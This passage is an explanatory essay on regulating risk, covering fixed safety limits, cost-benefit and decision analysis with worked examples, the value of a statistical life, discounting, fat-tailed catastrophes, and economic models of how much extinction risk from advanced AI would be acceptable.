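One worry is that a designer who has met a limit has no reason to go further. McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the dose limits set a maximum and ALARA kept exposure as low as practical below it. The NRC replies that the limits are well below the doses associated with health effects, and its proposal would require stricter precautions as doses approached the limits. The agency says that the limits remain unchanged, but the American Nuclear Society reports in *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* that it also proposed raising those for effluents, the radioactive material that plants release. The rule was still a proposal when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in late August in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

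Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem, two Norwegian risk researchers, made a similar criticism of the offshore oil industry in 2005. Norwegian regulations required each operator to set risk acceptance criteria, another name for fixed limits. Aven and Vinnem argued that these criteria encourage companies to focus on meeting them instead of looking for the best overall design and safety measures. Once an analysis shows that a platform is under the limit, the discussion tends to end, even if a cheap change would make the platform much safer.

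Vatn thinks that companies often choose these criteria rather arbitrarily, and that setting many of them leads to poor designs. He reports that Aven had earlier advised setting limits on deaths only for individual risk and for large accidents, and setting none for the regularity of oil production, where a limit would needlessly rule out solutions. This is a good argument for having few limits and for continuing to look for improvements after a design meets them, but a weaker argument for having no limits at all.

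Delegation is also harder than it sounds. Hansson notes that studies of exposed people may fail to detect an increase of 1 in 100 in the lifetime risk of a common fatal disease, whereas the limits people usually propose are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. An inspector therefore cannot tell whether a factory meets such a limit by counting deaths. Somebody has to calculate the risk, and choosing the assumptions for that calculation requires the judgement that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary. Delegation works better when the regulator turns the limit into something an inspector can measure, such as a radiation dose or the concentration of a chemical in the air.

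### Convenient lists of options

Limits are especially useful when the decision maker cannot trust whoever drew up the list of options. The company that submitted only designs K and L could get L approved, despite its four expected deaths, because it left out the option of building nothing. A regulator with a limit of two expected deaths would refuse L whatever else was on the list.

The company might instead try to influence the limit. Norwegian operators set their own criteria, so an operator that already knows what its platform can achieve may choose a limit the platform will meet. A company could also divide a large works into several small ones, each below the limit. HSE's criterion for large accidents guards against this by counting everything one company controls at one location as a single activity. A limit is hard to manipulate only if someone other than the company sets it before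 seeing the designs and defines what it covers.

### A limit first, then a comparison

A regulator can use a limit to remove some options and then compare the rest. Vatn sets this out formally for oil platforms. The decision maker specifies the accidents that matter most, such as one that kills five or more people, and sets a maximum probability for each. The rule is then:

choose the option with the highest expected utility, provided that pᵢ is below its limit for every specified accident i

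Here pᵢ is the probability of accident i, and utility measures how much the decision maker values an outcome, including its cost and pollution as well as its safety. No saving can make up for exceeding a limit.

Suppose the regulator in the plant example will pay $1.5 million to prevent a death but allows at most two expected deaths. At first only K passes, although L is better by the regulator's own values. The limit therefore costs $1.5 million, the difference between K's total burden and L's. When M appears with 0.8 expected deaths, both K and M pass, and the comparison selects M. The limit alone would not choose between them. If tests then show that M has five expected deaths, K is again the only design that passes.

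A loose limit, like HSE's, removes only extreme options and leaves nearly all of the choice to the comparison. An error in the number does more harm when the limit is strict, because the limit then largely determines which option is chosen.

The NRC has tried several combinations of fixed limits and cost-benefit analysis. In 1980 its advisory committee proposed upper limits with lower goals beneath them, and wanted plants to make further improvements wherever these were cost-effective. The 1983 version stopped the cost-benefit analysis once a plant had met all its design objectives, and the final statement of 1986 left out the cost-benefit guideline. By then the committee worried that such analysis would become the major factor in safety decisions. The ALARA proposal of 2026 would likewise keep a limit and remove the duty to look for reasonable improvements below it.

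### When no option passes

If the regulator allowed only 0.5 expected deaths, K, L and M would all fail. The company should then build none of them, provided that building nothing passes the same test. Building nothing might fail if the new plant was going to replace an old and dangerous one, because the old one would keep running.

HSE considers a ban when no available measure can make a risk tolerable, or when the public does not believe that the measures will work. Such bans are rare. British law prohibits 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose vapour is very difficult to control, and pottery glazes that contain raw lead. Potters could give up raw lead because manufacturers had developed glazes that release much less lead. A ban is easier to defend when a better option exists, and the prospect of a ban can give companies a reason to look for better options.

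Sometimes a ban cannot remove the danger. Banning asbestos does nothing about the asbestos already in buildings, and somebody has to take it out before demolition. Firefighters may have to run a risk in the unacceptable band for a short time to save lives. HSE allows for such cases and looks for the best option overall.

The mayor below the cracked dam is in the same position, since both staying and evacuating would exceed any plausible limit. The mayor cannot obey a rule that forbids both, and so has to compare them. Whoever writes a limit should therefore say in advance who may exceed it, in what circumstances and for how long. The exception should end with the emergency. Once the storm is over, the town has to repair the dam or drain the reservoir before people move back.

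## Cost-benefit analysis and decision analysis

After using a limit to rule out some options, a regulator still has to choose among the rest. Formal analysis quantifies the five steps of a decision and computes which option is best. Its two main forms have different origins. *Collective Decisions Involving Risk* (Dobell and Parson, 1986) explains that cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's effects on everyone in a society, usually with a single best guess for each unknown quantity. Decision analysis began with one person facing uncertainty, and it uses probabilities throughout. Analysts who study risks to the public usually combine the two.

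Suppose a company has designed a battery that stores solar power at home. The battery would be worth $12 million a year to the company and its customers together for ten years, until something better replaces it. Engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that its cells have a flaw, in which case fires will kill 20 people in the tenth year. The company has four options:

- release the battery now
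- release it now with a fireproof casing, which costs $30 million to introduce and would prevent nine deaths in ten
- wait a year, at the cost of that year's $12 million, run a $2 million test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and add the casing only if the test gives a warning
- drop the product, which costs and gains nothing

### Adding up costs and benefits

The analyst first lists the consequences of each option for everyone it affects and puts a money value on them. Sales revenue is a poor guide to this value. Dobell and Parson give the example of a free public highway, which earns no revenue but benefits the people who drive on it. The analyst asks what drivers would pay to use it if they had to. The analyst also counts harm to outsiders, such as illness among a pulp mill's neighbours and damage to nearby farms from its smoke.

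The next step is to discount, which means giving less weight to costs and benefits that come later. Van Horn and Wilson (1976), in *The Status of Risk-Benefit Analysis*, give the usual formula for net present value (NPV):

NPV = sum, from t = 0 to T, of (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and T is the last year the analysis covers. The rule is to choose the option with the highest NPV. Doing nothing has an NPV of zero here, so the rule rejects every option with a negative NPV.

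Suppose the discount rate is 3 per cent and preventing a death is valued at $14 million. Ten years of benefits are then worth $102.4 million today. Releasing the plain battery brings four expected deaths (20 per cent of 20). These cost $56 million in year ten, or $41.7 million today, which leaves an NPV of $60.7 million. Adding the casing reduces the expected deaths to 0.4, which cost $4.2 million today. The casing itself costs $30 million, so the NPV is $68.2 million. The company should add the casing, and the acceptable risk is 0.4 expected deaths.

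### What a statistical life is worth

The $14 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL). It does not mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains how a VSL is calculated. If people will pay an average of $10 each to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $1 million.

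Economists often estimate the figure from wages. They compare workers in jobs with different death rates, adjust for education, age and other things that affect pay, and see how much extra the dangerous jobs pay:

VSL = extra pay per year / extra chance of death per year

In *The Value of Saving a Life* (1976), the economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen found that men in risky occupations earned about $200 a year more for an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death, which implies a VSL of about $200,000. Fischhoff and colleagues compared this with Rappoport's estimate of $2,000,000, a tenfold difference that is large enough to reverse many decisions. One difficulty with using wages is that people who take very dangerous jobs may mind danger less than others do. They may also not know how dangerous the job is, or may have no better offer, in which case the extra pay is a poor measure of how much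 they value safety.

Official American values are now much higher. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The method has stayed the same, so the increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes. EPA's guidelines have long recommended $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts adjust in a similar way. Both agencies use one average for the whole population, so an analysis does not count a poor person's death as a smaller loss, even though richer people would pay more for safety.

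### Why later deaths count for less

At 3 per cent a year, $100 invested today becomes $134 in ten years, so a cost of $134 in year ten has a present value of $100. Discounted at the same rate, a death in year ten counts as 0.74 of a death today. At 7 per cent it counts as 0.51, so the casing is no longer worth buying.

Many people object to discounting future deaths because a death is no less bad for happening later. Defenders answer that money not spent on safety today could earn a return and save more people later. This is a good reply only if somebody will actually invest the money and later spend it on safety, rather than pay it out to shareholders. Van Horn and Wilson thought analysts should usually discount risks at the same rate as other costs. If saving a life will become cheaper or a pollutant more harmful, they wrote, the analyst should change the costs and benefits for those years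 rather than the discount rate.

Circular A-4, the US government's instructions to its agencies, dates from 2003 and uses two discount rates. According to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the 3 per cent rate represents how society trades present against future consumption, and the 7 per cent rate the average pre-tax return on private capital. A revision in November 2023 replaced them with a default of 2 per cent (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The government rescinded the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Joseph Cordes, an economist who had reviewed the 2023 draft, thought its proposed rate of 1.7 per cent was too precise and perhaps too low, and suggested about 3 per cent, with higher and lower alternatives. Britain uses a discount rate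 of 3.5 per cent.

The choice of discount rate matters most when effects are distant. At 3 per cent, about 370 deaths 200 years from now count the same as one death today. Some economists therefore favour a rate that declines over time, arguing that nobody knows the right rate so far ahead. Cordes warned that how the rate declines depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about that uncertainty.

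### The decision tree

Waiting for the test is harder to evaluate with a single best guess, because what the company does next year depends on the result. Decision analysts draw such a problem as a tree that branches at the company's choices and at events that depend on chance. The probabilities at each chance point add up to one. The analyst works backwards from the ends of the branches, averaging the outcomes by probability at each chance point and keeping the best option at each choice.

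The probabilities can come from past frequencies, as with deaths per mile on similar roads. Nobody has a record of failures for a new battery, so the 20 per cent is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly the engineers believe in the flaw. Evidence then revises it by Bayes' rule. The test gives a warning for 70 per cent of flawed designs and 30 per cent of sound ones:

chance of a warning = (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.38

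chance of a flaw, given a warning = 0.14 / 0.38 = 37 per cent

After a pass, the chance of a flaw drops to about 10 per cent. At those odds the casing is worth buying after a warning and not after a pass. The branches for waiting are therefore:

| Battery | Test result | Probability | What the company sells | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 0.56 | Plain battery | 0 |
| Sound | Warning | 0.24 | Battery with casing | 0 |
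| Flawed | Warning | 0.14 | Battery with casing | 2 |
| Flawed | Pass | 0.06 | Plain battery | 20 |

Waiting results in 1.48 expected deaths, mostly from the unlikely case in which a flawed battery passes. Waiting has an NPV of $62.2 million, so adding the casing immediately is still the best option.

The tree so far averages money, but decision analysts prefer to average utility, which measures how much the decision maker values each outcome. To find the utility of an intermediate outcome, an analyst can ask the decision maker what chance of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, would be as attractive as getting the intermediate one for certain. If the answer is 80 per cent, the outcome has a utility of 0.8 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

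expected utility = (p₁ × u₁) + (p₂ × u₂) + …

The justification for decision analysis is a theorem that anyone who satisfies four assumptions will choose the option with the highest expected utility. Dobell and Parson list these assumptions about a rational person: she can rank any two prospects; if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C; some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B; and if she is indifferent between two prospects, mixing each with the same third prospect leaves her indifferent. Some theorists doubt the last two assumptions when an outcome is extreme. For example, few people would name a chance of death that exactly balances a small prize.

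Comparing options by utility instead of dollar value can change the choice. At a 7 per cent discount rate, releasing the plain battery now has the highest NPV, $55.8 million against $51.4 million with the casing. But if the battery is flawed, the plain version produces a net loss of $58 million, while the version with the casing still produces a net gain. A decision maker who gives losses twice the weight of gains would score the plain battery at 44.2 and the one with the casing at 51.4, and so would add the casing.

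### Changing the inputs

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an input and checks whether the best option changes. The next table gives NPVs in millions of dollars. Its top row uses a VSL of $14 million, a discount rate of 3 per cent and the 70 per cent test, and each later row changes one of these.

| Assumption | Release now | Add the casing | Wait for the test | Expected deaths under the best option |
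|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60.7 | 68.2 | 62.2 | 0.4 |
| VSL of $7 million | 81.5 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 4 |
| Discount rate of 7 per cent | 55.8 | 51.4 | 49.9 | 4 |
| Test 90 per cent accurate | 60.7 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 0.76 |

A lower value of life raises the acceptable risk tenfold, and so does a higher discount rate. In the last row, a better test raises the acceptable risk from 0.4 to 0.76 expected deaths, even though the value placed on life is unchanged. The test makes it possible to avoid spending $30 million on a casing that is probably unnecessary, but it occasionally misses a flaw.

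The same figures give the value of information, which is how much better the company can expect to do if it has the information before it chooses. If it could learn for certain today whether the battery was flawed, it would gain $24 million on average, so no test can be worth more than that. If the tests were free and immediate, the 70 per cent test would be worth about $7 million and the 90 per cent test about $18 million. But the test and the lost year together cost about $13.7 million, so only the 90 per cent test is worth waiting for. The company should wait if the test is right more than about 81 per cent of the time.

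A test has no value in this sense if the company would do the same thing whatever the result. This is useful for judging calls for more research, which can be a way of postponing a decision that the research could not change.

### Missing options and consequences

The battery analysis left out a better option, as happened with plant designs K and L. The fires come only in the tenth year, so the company could start selling now, run the test during the first year, and recall the batteries if the test gives a warning. If the recall raises the cost of the casing from $30 million to $40 million, the NPV with the 70 per cent test is $70.2 million, which is higher than any value in the top row of the table. The acceptable risk becomes 1.48 expected deaths.

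An analysis can also omit consequences. In January 2026, EPA (2026) announced in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it would still estimate tons of emissions. The agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that the uncertainty had grown as the air became cleaner. It continued to state the industry's costs and savings in dollars.

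Resources for the Future, a research institute with long experience in such valuations, replied that uncertainty calls for a range of estimates, and that EPA had published such ranges for decades. Costs are uncertain too, but the agency kept estimating them. The institute has the stronger argument, because a benefit with no number tends to be counted as zero, a precise estimate that is almost certainly wrong. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's methods, called the zero value for lives saved "unprecedented", Newsday reported. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved when it set limits, according to ABC News (2026).

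The omission may matter little for the turbine rule. EPA expected the rule to save operators between $6 million and $87 million, depending on the discount rate and the number of new turbines, and to change yearly nitrogen oxide emissions by at most a few hundred tons. Much more is at stake in other rules. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032.

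EPA also repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, which officials said would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) pointed out in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this figure includes none of the standards' benefits. One of the agency's own calculations showed that the repeal could cost billions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the repeal's cost for cars and light trucks at more than $700 billion over 25 years.

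Defenders of formal analysis can point out that critics found these omissions because the agency had to publish its calculations. A minister who just announced that the standards were too strict would have given them less to check. But this defence works only if someone competent checks the calculations before the decision takes effect.

Some consequences, such as the loss of scenic beauty or a historic site, are hard to price. Dobell and Parson describe a dispute among analysts over whether to include them. Some leave them out so that guesses do not obscure the solid figures, while others include them because decision makers tend to ignore anything without a number. Van Horn and Wilson propose a third option, listing deaths, property damage, electricity and lost scenery in their own units and letting the decision maker weigh them. This suits people who have never put a price on such things,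 but the analysis does not resolve the hardest part of the decision, which is how much weight to give each consequence.

### Who gains and who loses

Adding up dollars doesn't show who gains and who loses. If the battery makes homeowners better off but its fires kill tenants in the flats above, the NPV is the same as if the homeowners had borne the risk themselves. Economists often defend the sum by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but the winners usually don't have to pay, and tenants who die can't be compensated.

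The 2023 version of Circular A-4 let agencies give more weight to costs and benefits that fall on poorer people. Cordes objected that a weighted total mixes two questions, whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs and whether both are distributed fairly. He preferred to show the unweighted total first, then who gains and who loses, and to leave the weighing to politicians. Van Horn and Wilson wanted benefits to exceed risks in each region as well as nationally, with taxes and payments to make up the difference. Their standard is close to Fischhoff's later test, that a technology be worthwhile for each person.

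### Errors that accumulate

Analysts can also be too sure of their numbers. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke reactor accidents down into failures of valves, switches and pumps, whose failure rates engineers knew, and combined those rates into probabilities for the whole plant. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. Such a calculation covers only the accidents that somebody has thought of. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables that served several safety systems. Van Horn and Wilson worried about this kind of simultaneous failure, but they still thought the methods powerful for finding the weak spots in a design, which requires less accuracy than estimating the absolute probability of a disaster.

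Sensitivity analysis helps less than it could because analysts often change one input at a time. In the battery example, adding the casing is still the best of the original options if only one of the probability of a flaw, the number of deaths or the value of life is a tenth lower. If all three are a tenth lower, releasing the plain battery is best, and the acceptable risk rises from 0.4 to 3.2 expected deaths. None of the three changes would look like bias to a reviewer, and an analyst who wanted a particular answer could make them all in good conscience. Analysts can vary the inputs together by drawing thousands of random combinations, but the result still depends on the ranges they choose.

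### The Pinto

In 1973 Ford sent American regulators an analysis of a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It assumed that an $11 improvement to each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks would prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Ford valued a death at $200,000, a figure based on the regulators' own, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700:

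cost = 12.5 million × $11 = $137.5 million

benefit = $36 million + $12.1 million + $1.5 million = $49.5 million

The magazine *Mother Jones* published the analysis in 1977, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. Readers concluded that Ford had put a price on its customers' lives and decided to let them burn. The next year a California jury awarded a boy burned in a Pinto $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed that the analysis was not specifically about the Pinto or about rear-end collisions, and that Ford had not used it to design the car.

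The result also depended on the value of a life. The benefits would have exceeded the cost at any value above about $690,000, and at Rappoport's $2 million they would have been $373.5 million, well above the cost. Much of the anger arose because a company had compared costs to itself and its customers with deaths among people who had no say and did not know about the calculation. A defender can argue that Ford's method was sound and only its value of a life was too low, but a higher value would not change that comparison.

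In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi gave people eligible for jury service accounts of car companies that had decided against a safety improvement. Participants tended to punish a company more heavily if it had done a cost-benefit analysis first, and using a higher value of life in the analysis did not reduce the punishment. This reaction gives companies a reason not to analyse risks, or not to write the analysis down.

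### Catastrophes without a limit

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a different problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Take an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, or one expected death. Suppose the probability falls only fivefold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Accidents that kill 10,000 then add two expected deaths, those that kill 100,000 add four, and those that kill a million add eight. The total depends on the largest accident the analyst includes, and the largest accidents, which contribute the most to it, are also the ones analysts know least about.

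Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes become improbable so quickly that they add almost nothing to the average. Weitzman argued that uncertainty about a distribution makes its tail fatter. Even if warming follows a bell curve, scientists have to estimate the curve's width from limited data, and allowing for the chance that it is much wider than they think makes extreme outcomes more probable.

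He combined this with a standard assumption about utility, that an extra unit of consumption matters more the poorer people are. The amount that society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future is then:

β × average of C^(−η)

C is future consumption as a share of today's, β allows for impatience, and η measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as people become poorer. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. The average is finite only if the probabilities of such collapses fall faster than these values rise. Under Weitzman's assumptions they do not, so the average is infinite. This result, which he called the dismal theorem, apparently implies that society should sacrifice almost anything now for a little insurance.

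Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite amount. The infinity can be avoided by assuming that consumption never falls below some floor, which amounts to putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. But the result then depends heavily on where the floor is set, and no data determine that. He concluded that economists should be much less confident in their cost-benefit analyses of climate policy.

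William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be sufficiently fat, and the utility function must treat the approach to zero consumption as infinitely bad. Anyone who accepted that function would have to spend without limit to avert even the most remote chance of extinction, and people do not behave that way. Nordhaus also pointed out that governments can learn as the climate changes and adjust their policies.

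In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck found that if the value of an extra unit of consumption is capped, a thin-tailed distribution could justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. The shape of the tail therefore does not determine how much to spend. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), he and Ian Martin added that society faces several possible catastrophes, and paying to avert one affects how much it should pay to avert another.

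These replies remove the infinity by setting a ceiling or floor, but where to set it is still a judgement about the worst cases. The problem applies to any technology whose worst outcome nobody can bound, including AI. If every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of an unlimited loss, then every option has the same infinite expected loss and the analysis cannot rank them. A bound makes ranking possible, and an analyst can try several bounds to see whether the best option changes. If it does, the decision maker should choose the bound rather than leave the choice to whoever built the model.

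## What formal analysis says about catastrophic AI risk

Some economists and philosophers have formally analysed how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI. They avoid the infinite losses in Weitzman's theorem by giving survival a finite value. Their answers range from about 2 per cent to 97 per cent, mostly because the researchers compare different options and value the outcomes differently.

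### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares two options. Society can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but has a one-off probability δ of killing everyone, or it can never adopt it. Being dead has a utility of zero, and a year of life has a utility of:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption per person as a multiple of today's, and γ is the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets it from the usual American value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old. This makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If γ is 2, ū is then 7 and the formula becomes:

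u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Doubling today's consumption raises the utility of a year from 6 to 6.5, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. If γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and utility has no ceiling.

Jones adds up discounted utility over all future years. When γ is 2, the total is:

welfare = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

Here g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate, which consists of 1 per cent for impatience (after allowing for births) plus the share of people who die each year, also 1 per cent at first. Society should adopt the AI if welfare with it, multiplied by the chance of survival, is greater than welfare without it:

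without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

largest acceptable δ = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 per cent

If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, r would fall to 0.015 and welfare with AI would rise to 458. The largest acceptable risk would then be 29 per cent. Jones's results for other cases, including one in which AI makes consumption infinite at once, are:

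| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower rows, people are already close to the ceiling on utility, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because, as Jones puts it, they are in the same units as extinction, so a person weighs one chance of dying against another.

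Curvature matters just as much when society can choose how long to run the AI. In a simpler model, each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. With a γ of 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but has a 1 in 3 chance of killing them all. With a γ of 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not start with either value of γ.

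The acceptable risk also depends on what would happen without AI. If the economy would otherwise not grow at all, people with the same values as in the main example would accept a risk of 12.2 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent, because their alternative would be worse.

### Adding delay and safeguards

Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out investment in safety, and that it may be best to delay an AI until nobody can make it any safer. Both options are easy to add to the example. Suppose that building now carries a 4 per cent risk of extinction. Ten more years of research would reduce this to 1 per cent, and so would safeguards that slow growth under AI from 10 to 6 per cent a year. With γ at 2, expected welfare is:

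| Option | Risk of extinction | Welfare if AI leaves the death rate unchanged | Welfare if AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 325 | 325 |
| Build now | 4% | 328 | 440 |
| Wait ten years, then build | 1% | 333 | 428 |
| Build now with safeguards | 1% | 334 | 449 |

If the only alternative is never to build, building now is the right choice in both columns. But in the first column, it is the worst of the three ways to build. When waiting is also an option, building now without safeguards is worthwhile only if its risk is below about 2.4 per cent, half the earlier limit.

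In the second column, waiting ten years is worse than building now. It would be worse even if the delay removed the risk entirely, because people would keep dying at the old rate in the meantime. Safeguards do best in both columns, but only because they are assumed to work and to cost fairly little.

*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model by adding the option of a pause and growth from sources other than AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for the pause results. The program had settled on plans that were better than similar plans but not the best overall. The corrected results include cases, missed in the original, where some pause is best.

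In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If s is the share of income spent, the best amount satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones starts with cautious figures: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption. Their product is 0.018, or spending of about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

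The full model allows effectiveness to change as spending rises. Its main case assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best plan is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. By the model's formula, this would reduce the risk to about 0.67 per cent, which is the acceptable risk because reducing it further would cost more than it was worth. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent, the best share is 8.3 per cent of GDP. When Jones drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best share averaged more than 8 per cent. In some draws the best amount was nothing, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

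### When to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without it, most of them within decades, whereas a successful superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if their yearly chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if:

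(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33.3 per cent.

These figures again assume that the alternative is never to launch. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make the system safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research raises people's chance of surviving the launch by more than ordinary deaths lower their chance of living to see it. For a system that starts with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below. The last column is derived from them.

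| Fall in risk per year of research | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1% |

The people in all four rows have the same values and face the same initial danger. They should accept a 69 per cent risk in one case and 1 per cent in another, purely because of how much safety they can gain by waiting.

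Changing the values can matter as much. Take a system with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent of its current level each year. The best plan is to launch at once if all future years count equally, but to wait 29 years if people discount the future at 3 per cent a year. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. If people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives as well, the best wait is 4.4 years. When research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best wait varies much less, from 6.7 to 11.3 years across the same four sets of values.

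Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, because researchers can then test the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. If the tests are informative, the best plan has no fixed release date. Developers release the system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. This helps only if they are willing to act on the results.

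A new alternative could also justify a longer wait. Bostrom suggests that if doctors were about to slow ageing by 90 per cent without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer system, since most people would live to see it.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The reading has some basis, since many of Bostrom's scenarios favour reaching AGI sooner than would happen by default. But Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, because nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. Such a pause might move the work to less scrupulous developers or become a permanent ban. A full analysis would have to compare the pauses that governments could enforce, including the chance of each going wrong.

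### Where the probabilities come from

All these models need a probability of catastrophe for each option. Jones called the yearly risks in the 2023 paper "completely made up". The 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. A survey shows what researchers believe, but not how a catastrophe would happen or which safeguard would prevent it.

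*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes building up such estimates with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes represent things that might be true, with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has several possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its causes' states.

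Consider phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of people clicked the link in emails from an automated AI system, against 12 per cent for traditional phishing. Suppose that attackers manage to produce emails of the better kind 60 per cent of the time, and that a company's filter stops half of those and 90 per cent of the rest. The chance that an employee clicks the link in a given email is:

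(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.54) + (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.12) = 17 per cent

If a new model lets attackers write the better kind 90 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 24 per cent. If the company instead improves its filter to stop 80 per cent of the better emails, it falls to 7 per cent. An analyst can also work backwards from a click to find that, at the original figures, an email that somebody clicked has a 97 per cent chance of being the better kind. An analyst can therefore use a network to estimate the risk of each option, with or without a particular safeguard, as a decision analysis requires.

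Real networks would combine test results, records of past attacks and expert opinions, giving more weight to more confident experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest a final node with states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable", whose probabilities change as evidence arrives. Their phishing network is only an illustration, and they do not calculate a final risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and put numbers on nine kinds of attack. For each they estimated the expected damage in a year:

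damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

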